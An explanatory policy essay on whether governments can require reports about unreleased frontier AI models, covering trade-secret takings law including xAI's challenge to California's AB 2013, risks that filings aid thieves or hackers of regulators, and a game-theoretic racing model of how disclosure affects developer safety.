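
The deciding factor was whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. This requires that the company had good grounds, not just a hope, to rely on the law's protection when it committed its money or handed over its information. Courts normally weigh this factor together with the economic damage and the character of the government's action, under the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case. In *Monsanto*, the Court found the expectation important enough to decide the matter alone.

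In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, interpreted companies' trade secret protection more broadly. Massachusetts had passed a law allowing the state to publish the ingredients in tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. Philip Morris had no explicit promise of secrecy, but, as Hattingh recounts, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The court struck the law down. Under the opinion, a state that wants to destroy a valuable secret must show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

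*Stolfi* reached the opposite result. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain price increases to a state agency, which publishes the information but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. That exception is similar to Hattingh's. The industry argued that every use of it would be a taking, although the agency had never used it to publish any of the thousands of claimed secrets it had received.

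The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. It reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry and that Oregon's own trade-secret law has allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987. Manufacturers also knew the terms when they chose to sell in Oregon, just as Monsanto knew the terms it faced after 1978. The judges added that an agency might publish only part of a secret and leave most of its value intact. One judge dissented on the free speech claim but agreed that the takings claim failed.

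The ruling doesn't settle what would happen if Oregon published a particular secret. The industry had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its possible uses, and the court said each disclosure would need its own examination. PhRMA (2026), the industry trade association's petition to the Supreme Court, overstates the decision by describing it as barring manufacturers from ever bringing takings claims.

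The Supreme Court may still take up the dispute. The petition asks whether companies in highly regulated industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). Moreno reported on 22 June that the justices had asked the federal government whether they should take the case (*Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). The Court's answer could affect disclosure laws in other industries (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026).

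Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't have a century of federal regulation behind them, so one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons doesn't apply. But they also lack the tobacco companies' long tradition of protection. The remaining question is what developers knew and when, and a court could judge that by the law at either of two times. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court looked at the law in force when the company submitted its data. A developer would prefer the law in force when it began spending money on the secret. The choice makes no difference for methods a company develops after a disclosure law passes, and the state's position is strongest there.

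Hattingh fears that unqualified redaction clauses will create an expectation of secrecy and make stricter laws harder to pass later. *Monsanto* suggests this fear is partly overdone. Congress promised secrecy in 1972 and withdrew the promise in 1978, and the government could publish what companies submitted from then on. However, a promise of secrecy still protects information that developers submitted under it. If California published old internal-use summaries that it had accepted in confidence, it would be in the same position as the EPA was with data submitted between 1972 and 1978. The risk of a lasting expectation is greater under the First Circuit's approach, where a habit of secrecy can create one without a promise. *Stolfi* binds federal trial courts in California, but not those in New York or Illinois.

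### xAI's suit against California

Elon Musk's company xAI is using these arguments in court to challenge a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems released since the start of 2022, and has no exemption for trade secrets. It applies to systems publicly available to Californians (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so it doesn't cover unreleased models. The suit is still relevant because it puts a developer's trade-secret objection, with evidence, before a court.

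In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that competitors could use this information to see what their own training lacked, and calls the law a "roadmap" for them. To show that it guards the information, it cites confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, security alerts and security tests. It also says that consumers care about how well a model works and have little use for technical details of its data.

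xAI makes two takings arguments in its motion. The more ambitious one treats publication as a per se taking, like the seizure of land, because it eliminates the owner's right to exclude others. If a court agreed, California would have to pay compensation regardless of the public benefit. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets, and the court in *Stolfi* rejected a similar one. The more conventional argument relies on the *Penn Central* factors. xAI says it began investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose its secrets. The law's retroactive reach helps xAI here, since a company can't avoid disclosure by withholding a model it has already released.

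xAI made its case harder by publishing a limited summary as a precaution and telling the court that the summary did not reveal its trade secrets. It fears that California will demand more. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, which leaves xAI to explain why its situation is different.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue but found its takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI had not shown that the law would implicate trade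 secrets at all. The order does not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal saying that the company had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law, lists several organisations planning to back California, including the Knight First Amendment Institute. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026),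 in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

So far the case suggests that a developer cannot defeat a disclosure law just by saying that AI companies have valuable secrets. The developer has to identify the secret, show that the law requires disclosing it, and explain how a competitor would use it. Doing this in open court could expose the secret, though judges can let parties file evidence under seal.

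### Why a confidential filing is different

Most of xAI's case would fail if AB 2013 required companies to send the information to an official who was legally bound to keep it confidential. Under *Monsanto*, the owner of a trade secret loses the property right by disclosing the secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". A company that disclosed a secret only to such an official would keep its property right, and its competitors would not learn the secret.

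Each of the *Penn Central* factors then favours the state more strongly. The economic damage is small unless the information leaks. The government no longer gives anything to rivals, who xAI says are the main beneficiaries of publication. And a company has little basis to claim that its expectation of secrecy was broken when the law promises secrecy. Hattingh makes the related point, in xAI's favour, that reports to regulators might meet some of the public's need with less harm than publication.

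To show that training data is valuable, xAI cites court protective orders in lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. These orders let opposing lawyers examine confidential material but restrict wider disclosure, so xAI's example also shows that information can remain a trade secret after someone outside the company has read it.

A law that requires developers to report to the government can face constitutional objections even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that a confidential report to the government could never amount to compelled speech. It applied its most demanding standard to a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children. *Stolfi* later explained that the outcome depended on the kind of report, since the state had forced companies to give opinions on a contested political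 subject. A developer could try to argue that *NetChoice* also covers catastrophic-risk assessments because, unlike benchmark scores, they involve judgement, although mostly on technical questions.

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, argued for combining secrecy with oversight in testimony to a House subcommittee, published by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she works. She said the government has equally critical national security interests in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and in monitoring what they build, and that it can pursue both. Trade-secret law allows this, but an agency would also need adequate security to keep the information it receives secret.

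### Three statements, tested

Suppose a developer has to report its unreleased model's score on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. If nobody outside the company knows the score, it could in principle be a trade secret. But the developer would struggle to prove its value, because the score doesn't reveal the developer's methods and companies publish such scores when they launch a model. The case for secrecy would be strongest if the score were high enough to reveal a lead nobody suspected.

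The public interest in disclosing a test score depends on what the test measures. A score for hacking or for help with biological weapons resembles the safety data that Congress opened to the public in 1978, and Hattingh's exception would probably cover it. The exception less clearly covers a RE-Bench score, because faster AI research isn't in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The company has a stronger trade secret claim over the share of its computing power that it uses for internal research. Chan and colleagues placed the division of computing power among their most sensitive metrics, and a competitor could learn from the figure how heavily the company favored research over serving customers. xAI made a similar claim about the size of its datasets, and its setback shows that a developer would need to explain what a rival could do with the number. Outside estimates make the exact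 figure less valuable but not worthless, and the claim would be weaker still if the company reported only a broad range.

The figure alone is also of little use for judging catastrophic risk, so a developer could probably keep it out of a public document even under Hattingh's exception. It would be more useful to an official tracking automation, and the company would have little ground for a takings claim if the filing were confidential.

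A training recipe is the clearest trade secret of the three. It consists of the data mixture, the order of the training stages, and the settings that make a model good at research. A competitor could use it immediately and skip years of failed experiments. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to publish safety data but continued to protect manufacturing processes. A state that forced a developer to publish a whole recipe would face a serious takings claim and would give the method to anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model.

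The public may still have reason to know what a company left out of its training data. CAIDP argues that removing certain material is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it without some information about the data. The company could say that it removed the material, and which hazards it had in mind, without explaining how its filters work. If an official needed to know whether the filters were effective, an examiner bound to secrecy could inspect them at the company's offices without taking copies.

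## Would disclosure help spies and hackers?

A law that binds an official to secrecy protects a developer's trade secrets from competitors, but it can't stop a hacker from breaking into the official's computer. The security objection therefore applies to confidential filings as well as published ones. It also matters to people who don't care about any company's profits, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

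### Four ways a report could help an attacker

A report on an unreleased capability could do harm in four ways:

- It could show which company is worth attacking. News that one developer's internal model has become much better at hacking or AI research would tell a thief whose model to steal, and when.
- It could contain technical knowledge that is useful in itself, such as a training method.
- It could describe the company's defences, including how staff guard the weights and which weaknesses they haven't fixed.
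- It could end up in a government store that holds filings from several companies, so that one break-in exposes them all.

A published report exposes whatever it contains about targets, methods and defences, while a confidential one exposes this information only if someone steals or leaks it. But a developer is likely to put more into a filing that it expects to stay secret. Confidentiality therefore replaces a certain but small exposure with an uncertain and possibly larger one.

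### How thieves get into AI companies

In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Each is meant to stop a particular class of attacker, described by the people, time and money it could put into one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
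|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
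| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND makes a weaker claim about level 5 than about the other levels, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system stops most operations of that kind. Few outsiders know which level each company has reached. According to AI Frontiers, Google stated in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 that its security was aligned with level 2. That level should stop a lone professional but not a criminal group, a determined insider or a foreign intelligence service. Google's security may have improved since then.

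Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes, so getting a copy out of a company is difficult but possible. None of the reporting laws requires companies to submit the weights. A report could help someone steal them only by showing which company to target or describing its defences.

Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train or run a model better, are easier to steal. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, told the senators that such a secret is often a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry secrets to a new employer in their heads. These insights are also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A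 thief could apply a stolen training technique to several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But the thief would need enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the technique.

RAND asked 20 specialists in AI research and security how such thefts happen. From their answers and published cases, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 methods of attack, including bribery, planted job candidates, eavesdropping and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, especially employees who let something slip at a conference or in casual conversation. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former staff. The experts rated what is feasible, not how often each kind of theft happens.

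Toner describes several actual thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

The best-documented case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes more than 2,000 pages of trial evidence covering Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was meanwhile pursuing business in China, and prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge to make it seem he was in the office. Mint's *500 secret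 AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his start-up wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

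Nothing in the accounts of these thefts suggests that the thieves relied on company disclosures. Ding already worked at Google, and the other attackers targeted a messaging system and a supplier. This evidence is useful but biased, because it covers only thefts that were detected, and competent intelligence services try to avoid detection.

Distillation is another kind of copying, and it needs no break-in. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models, using over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million interactions. She thinks the technique gave Chinese developers at least some benefit, but says nobody can tell from public information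 how much. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model.

Distillation is a weak reason to oppose reports on unreleased models. Copiers need a model's answers to train on, and they can't get them from a model that only the company can use or from a test score in a report. Companies accept a much larger risk of distillation whenever they put a model on sale.

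### When hackers break into the regulator

Government offices have lost companies' confidential information several times. The closest parallel to a store of AI security reports is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through which American chemical facilities told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) which dangerous chemicals they held, in what quantities and how they stored them. High-risk sites also had to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, which could cover fences, locks, alarms and computer defences.

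A hacker got into the system between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that the intruder installed a web shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands remotely, on a device made by the company Ivanti and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had copied the filings or moved beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the information and kept the keys where that type of access couldn't reach them, but it still warned the facilities that someone might have seen their submissions. Security Affairs reported that the attack also hit a system that federal, state and local officials used to share security assessment tools.

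Nobody can be certain that the intruder took nothing. But the files would have been hard to read even if copied, which is probably the main reason the breach did so little known damage.

A breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, was much worse. An intruder used an account with administrator privileges to read officials' email. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (2025) that hackers spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year, until Microsoft noticed in February 2025. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had accessed supervision information supplied by banks.

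Banks routinely send the OCC reports on their cybersecurity and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Some people familiar with the matter feared that the hacked emails included these documents, which could show hackers how to attack the banks. As of April 2025, the OCC had not said whether they did. After the breach, which many banks learned of from the press according to S&P Global, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the agency electronically, though its examiners could still see material at the banks. A developer that lost confidence in an AI regulator could also share less information, and could do so quietly if the law prescribed little about what each filing had to contain.

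The closest parallel to a leak about an unreleased model came in December 2020, when hackers accessed documents that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine candidate. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that neither its own systems nor Pfizer's had been breached. The EMA later confirmed that some companies' documents had appeared online, and Mezher (2021), in *Cyberattack*, reported the agency's finding that they had been altered first. A thief could likewise alter a developer's safety test results before leaking them, and the developer might then have to publish the real results to correct the forgeries.

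Criminals have also stolen information from a regulator. In 2016 a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and passed unpublished material to traders. The SEC (2019) charged nine defendants over the scheme. According to National Law Review, the traders used the material to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The hacker found the earnings in test files, which companies could submit in advance to check that EDGAR would accept their real filings. Some companies had put their real unpublished earnings in these files, and could have avoided the loss by using dummy figures.

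Hackers also breached the US government office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Lyngaas's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments* cites three American officials who blamed Chinese hackers. The intrusion was part of a wider attack on the Treasury Department's unclassified system. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers probably used a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, an outside supplier. Neither account establishes whether the hackers took any company's filings.

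Officials can cause leaks without receiving a report. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models in July 2025. That mistake could have done more harm than leaking a report, because it involved access to the models themselves.

These cases show that the danger is real, though not how often government stores leak, since stores that are never breached don't make the news. The damage depended heavily on what the office held and how it stored it. A break-in at California's emergency office today would probably yield a few short summaries of risk. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have created a much better target, because companies would have reported every quarter on how they protected their weights, and those reports together would have resembled the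 chemical sites' security plans.

### How much would a report add?

Developers who object to disclosure tend to pass over Toner's point that commercially sensitive information is already on their own systems, where spies can try to steal it. Reporting therefore adds only the risk that a thief gets something from the government that they could not have got from the company.

That extra chance is easy to calculate if the two thefts are independent. Let *p* be the chance that a thief gets the information from the company, and *q* the chance of getting it from the government's copy. The chance of getting it from at least one of them is *p* + *q* − *pq*, so filing the report adds:

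*q* × (1 − *p*)

In an invented example, the company's copy has a 30% chance of being stolen and the government's copy has a 10% chance. Filing the report then raises the total risk from 30% to 37%, an increase of 7 percentage points. If the company improves its security until its own risk is 1%, filing adds 9.9 points, and the government's copy accounts for nearly all the risk. Toner's argument is therefore strongest when companies are easy to steal from, and it weakens as their security improves. The number of copies also matters. If the company's risk is 30% and four offices each have a 10% chance of losing the file, filing adds about 24 points. These figures assume that the thefts are independent. In practice, a spy service that can steal from one of these places can probably steal from the others, so the true increases would be somewhat smaller.

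The formula applies only to information that outsiders can't already get elsewhere, and they can get a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from published benchmark results or from the content and speed of its answers. A company that hires a rival's researcher may learn much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a spy could learn key secrets at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows.

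Aschenbrenner was arguing for tighter security, so he had reason to present the situation as bleak. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes, without offering evidence, that China downloads American companies' AI research every night. Aschenbrenner also says that leading developers had stopped publishing their advances, so scientific papers now reveal less than they once did.

Public sources contain the least information about the capabilities that reporting laws are meant to reveal. A spy could find it extremely valuable to learn that a developer had quietly built a system able to automate its research. Aschenbrenner says the theft of such a model's weights is the scenario that worries him most, because the thief could immediately use the model to speed up their own research.

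A report would help a major intelligence service decide when to attack more than which company to attack. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount standard level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. Such a state can attack every leading developer. It would gain more from learning that a particular model had just improved because, as AI Frontiers points out, a thief who wants to reach the frontier has to take the model before its release. A criminal group with a smaller budget would have more use for a list of targets, and would be more likely to find one in a published document, although the EDGAR thieves stole filings before they were published.

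Details of defences would probably add the most to what attackers know. RAND publishes 44 general methods of attack, and large developers in California must publish an outline of their defences, but an attacker can't look up which methods would work against a particular company this month. A filing that contained recent security test results might show this, and would be worth stealing even if it contained nothing about the model.

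Toner thinks companies should share test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their safety measures are sufficient, and data on internal use and the automation of AI research. She argues that this information overlaps little with trade secrets. It also reveals little about computer security, except for the reasoning about safety measures, where she would allow companies to redact sensitive details. Test results and data on automation could still alert thieves to a valuable model, which is a reason to send the most revealing figures to an official instead of the public.

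### Can governments protect models they don't know about?

Unlike developers, some people who worry about espionage see it as a reason for more disclosure. AI Frontiers describes policymakers as "flying blind" about companies' internal models and calls for the government to require more information about them, including plans for securing them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about advanced American models than American officials know. Officials might then learn of a powerful model only after someone had stolen it and used it against them.

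The argument relies on the claim that companies can't defend themselves against states without help, which is well supported. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that companies may need government help with some of the measures required for levels 4 and 5, including strict vetting of staff, isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if it made the theft its top priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security.

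A report wouldn't necessarily bring that help. Under the state laws, the quarterly summaries go to emergency managers or, in New York, a financial regulator. Toner places the relevant federal work at the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which run small voluntary programmes with companies. Unless a state office passes on what it learns, the people who know most about foreign hackers won't see it. The summaries may also omit the model most worth protecting, if it is merely excellent at AI research.

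Much of the proposed help doesn't depend on knowing about a particular model either. The Cipher Brief calls for intelligence agencies to warn developers about foreign operations and for federal agencies to publish security guidance. AI Frontiers proposes simulated attacks by government experts and a program like the Department of Energy's CRISP, which shares threat intelligence with operators of critical infrastructure. Toner asks the Justice Department to make sure slow security clearances don't keep AI companies' staff from information they need. Officials could do all of this now because they already know which few companies to contact.

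Companies can help each other too. Toner says they already share some information about distillation and other threats under a 2015 law, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust suits. Guidance from the Justice Department could remove that fear without requiring companies to file anything about their capabilities.

Reporting would matter more for deciding when a company needs protection against states. Defences at levels 4 and 5 take years to prepare and can slow research, so a developer has a commercial reason to put them off. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a measure that slows one company by 10%, which could hurt it against its rivals even though the country would be better off if every company adopted the measure. A government that knew an internal model had become good at hacking or AI research could press the developer to act, or pay for part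 of the work. Without a report, it would depend on the developer to raise the alarm against its own commercial interest.

Reporting thefts promptly would have a clearer benefit. Toner cites a July 2024 New York Times report on the 2023 OpenAI breach. Other developers could have used an early warning of how the hacker got in, and officials could have passed one on without naming OpenAI or describing any of its models. The state laws don't clearly provide for this because they define a critical safety incident narrowly.

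Any government that asks for such reports also has to protect them. Aschenbrenner wants the state to take over much of the security work but concedes that its own record is imperfect. His examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Toner suggests using existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to make companies share information "via secure channels". That could get the information to officials who can help. Before requiring a company to hand it over, she would compare how securely each possible recipient could store it.

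## Would disclosure make rivals race faster?

A competitor may be able to profit from an unreleased model just by hearing what it can do, without stealing it. The news may end a competitor's doubts about trying the same thing, or show a competitor already trying that it is behind. Either competitor may respond by buying more computing power, moving people from safety work to research, or cutting short the testing of its next model. Race signaling is this effect of a disclosure on what rivals believe about a developer's lead, and so on how fast and how carefully they work.

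Even people who distrust developers can take this objection seriously, because a dangerous model built in a hurry could harm anyone. Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, raise it too, and would publish at most a summary of how a company divides its computing power. Yet they call the danger of a faster race minimal, arguing that disclosure would help regulators and other outsiders oversee developers better. Better oversight may justify accepting the danger, but it doesn't make rivals less likely to speed up.

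### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he describes fit a report on an unreleased capability.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in AI, a training recipe. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable team needs. He adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something people already know. Every frontier developer knows that AI might automate AI research, so a report that one of them had done it would mostly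 confirm that it is possible and make it seem more urgent.

Bostrom's *competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something. His *signaling hazard* concerns what an act reveals about the person who performs it, as when a serious academic avoids a topic that attracts cranks for fear of being taken for one. Race signaling, despite its name, is closer to his idea and attention hazards.

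The *norm hazard* is less obvious and may matter more. People keep up some good behaviour because they expect it of one another, and accurate news that others have stopped can end it. If developers test carefully partly because they believe their rivals do, a truthful report that one rival had skipped its tests would give them less reason to continue.

Bostrom also sees hazards in secrecy, because someone who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, so his list can explain how a report might speed up a race but not whether it would.

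### A model of two racing teams

Two years later Bostrom and two colleagues built a mathematical model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four ingredients:

- **Capability**, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely.
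- **Safety level**, *s*, is how much care the team chooses to take, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, works without a disaster.
- **The score** is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, so care costs speed.
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

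A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when *µ* is small, but not when *µ* is large. Under each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, so that a rival's safe success is worth only 0.2 to the loser.

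**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n* for *n* teams. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

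*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

which here is 1 / 1.6, or 0.625. The probability of disaster is 37.5%.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team now knows that it is weak, and gambles. A team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

or *x* / 1.8 in this example. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages about 0.37. The probability of disaster rises to 63%.

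**Each team knows everyone's capability.** Only the gap between the leading team and the next one matters. The leader sets its safety level at the gap divided by *e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. If *e* is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own below 0.05, so its AI would be worth at most 0.05 to it. A safe win by the leader is worth 0.2 to the second team. Letting the leader win is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by overtaking. Averaged over all possible gaps for this *e*, the probability of disaster is 59%.

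This isn't the only equilibrium when capabilities are public. If the second team takes almost no care, the leader has to take less care to stay in front, and the leader's safety level can settle anywhere between the gap and the gap divided by *e*. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these outcomes. The most reckless one would give a 67% chance of disaster, which would make public knowledge worse than private knowledge in this example. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), supports their choice. It shows that if luck plays any part in who wins, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches the safest outcome as luck matters less.

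The answer also changes with the settings. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Setting | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, enmity 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| *µ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* = 2, enmity 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

The race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, than when they know more. But Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they say that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Moving from the middle column, where each team knows only its own capability, to the last, where each knows both, makes the race safer in the first two rows and more dangerous in the third. At an enmity of 0.8, the change comes when *µ* is about 1.54. Above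 that, a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as *µ* grows. Teams that know each other's capabilities take big risks whenever those capabilities are close, which remains fairly common.

### Which comparison fits disclosure?

The largest jump in the first row, from 38% to 63%, happens when a team discovers its own capability. Developers do that by testing their own models, so the jump has little to do with disclosure between companies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues justified assuming that teams don't know their own capability by saying that people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has run a model on research tasks for months knows much more than that. Neither passing nor repealing a reporting law would take this knowledge away.

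The relevant comparison is therefore between rivals knowing only their own capabilities and knowing everyone's. Publishing capabilities lowers the chance of disaster by about four percentage points in the example with *µ* = 1 and raises it by about eight in the example with *µ* = 2. The real effect would probably be smaller in either direction, because rivals already know something about each other from released products, published scores and the people they hire.

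These averages hide a wide spread. Suppose the leading team's capability is 0.9, with *µ* = 1 and enmity 0.8. If it knows only its own capability, its safety level is 0.5 whoever it is up against. If both capabilities are public, the result depends on the rival:

- With a rival at 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%.
- With a rival at 0.5, nothing changes.
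- With a rival at 0.1, the leader can afford complete safety, and the danger disappears.

A published benchmark score could thus ease a race or intensify it, depending on how close the competitors turn out to be. The model gives some support to the objection when developers are months apart, but it doesn't support the general claim that rivals who know more will race harder.

The model also leaves out much of what worries people about disclosure. Capability is fixed, so a team can't learn a method from a rival's disclosure or respond by spending more. Each team chooses once how careful to be and never sees how the others react. All teams learn everything at the same moment, whereas a company that volunteers a result tells its rivals about itself and learns nothing in return. The percentages apply to a hypothetical contest and aren't forecasts for AI.

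### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues study states racing for a dangerous military technology, and let luck into the contest. Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level, and the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

*e*^(*m* *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* *k*₂))

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. If *m* is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the contest turns into the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

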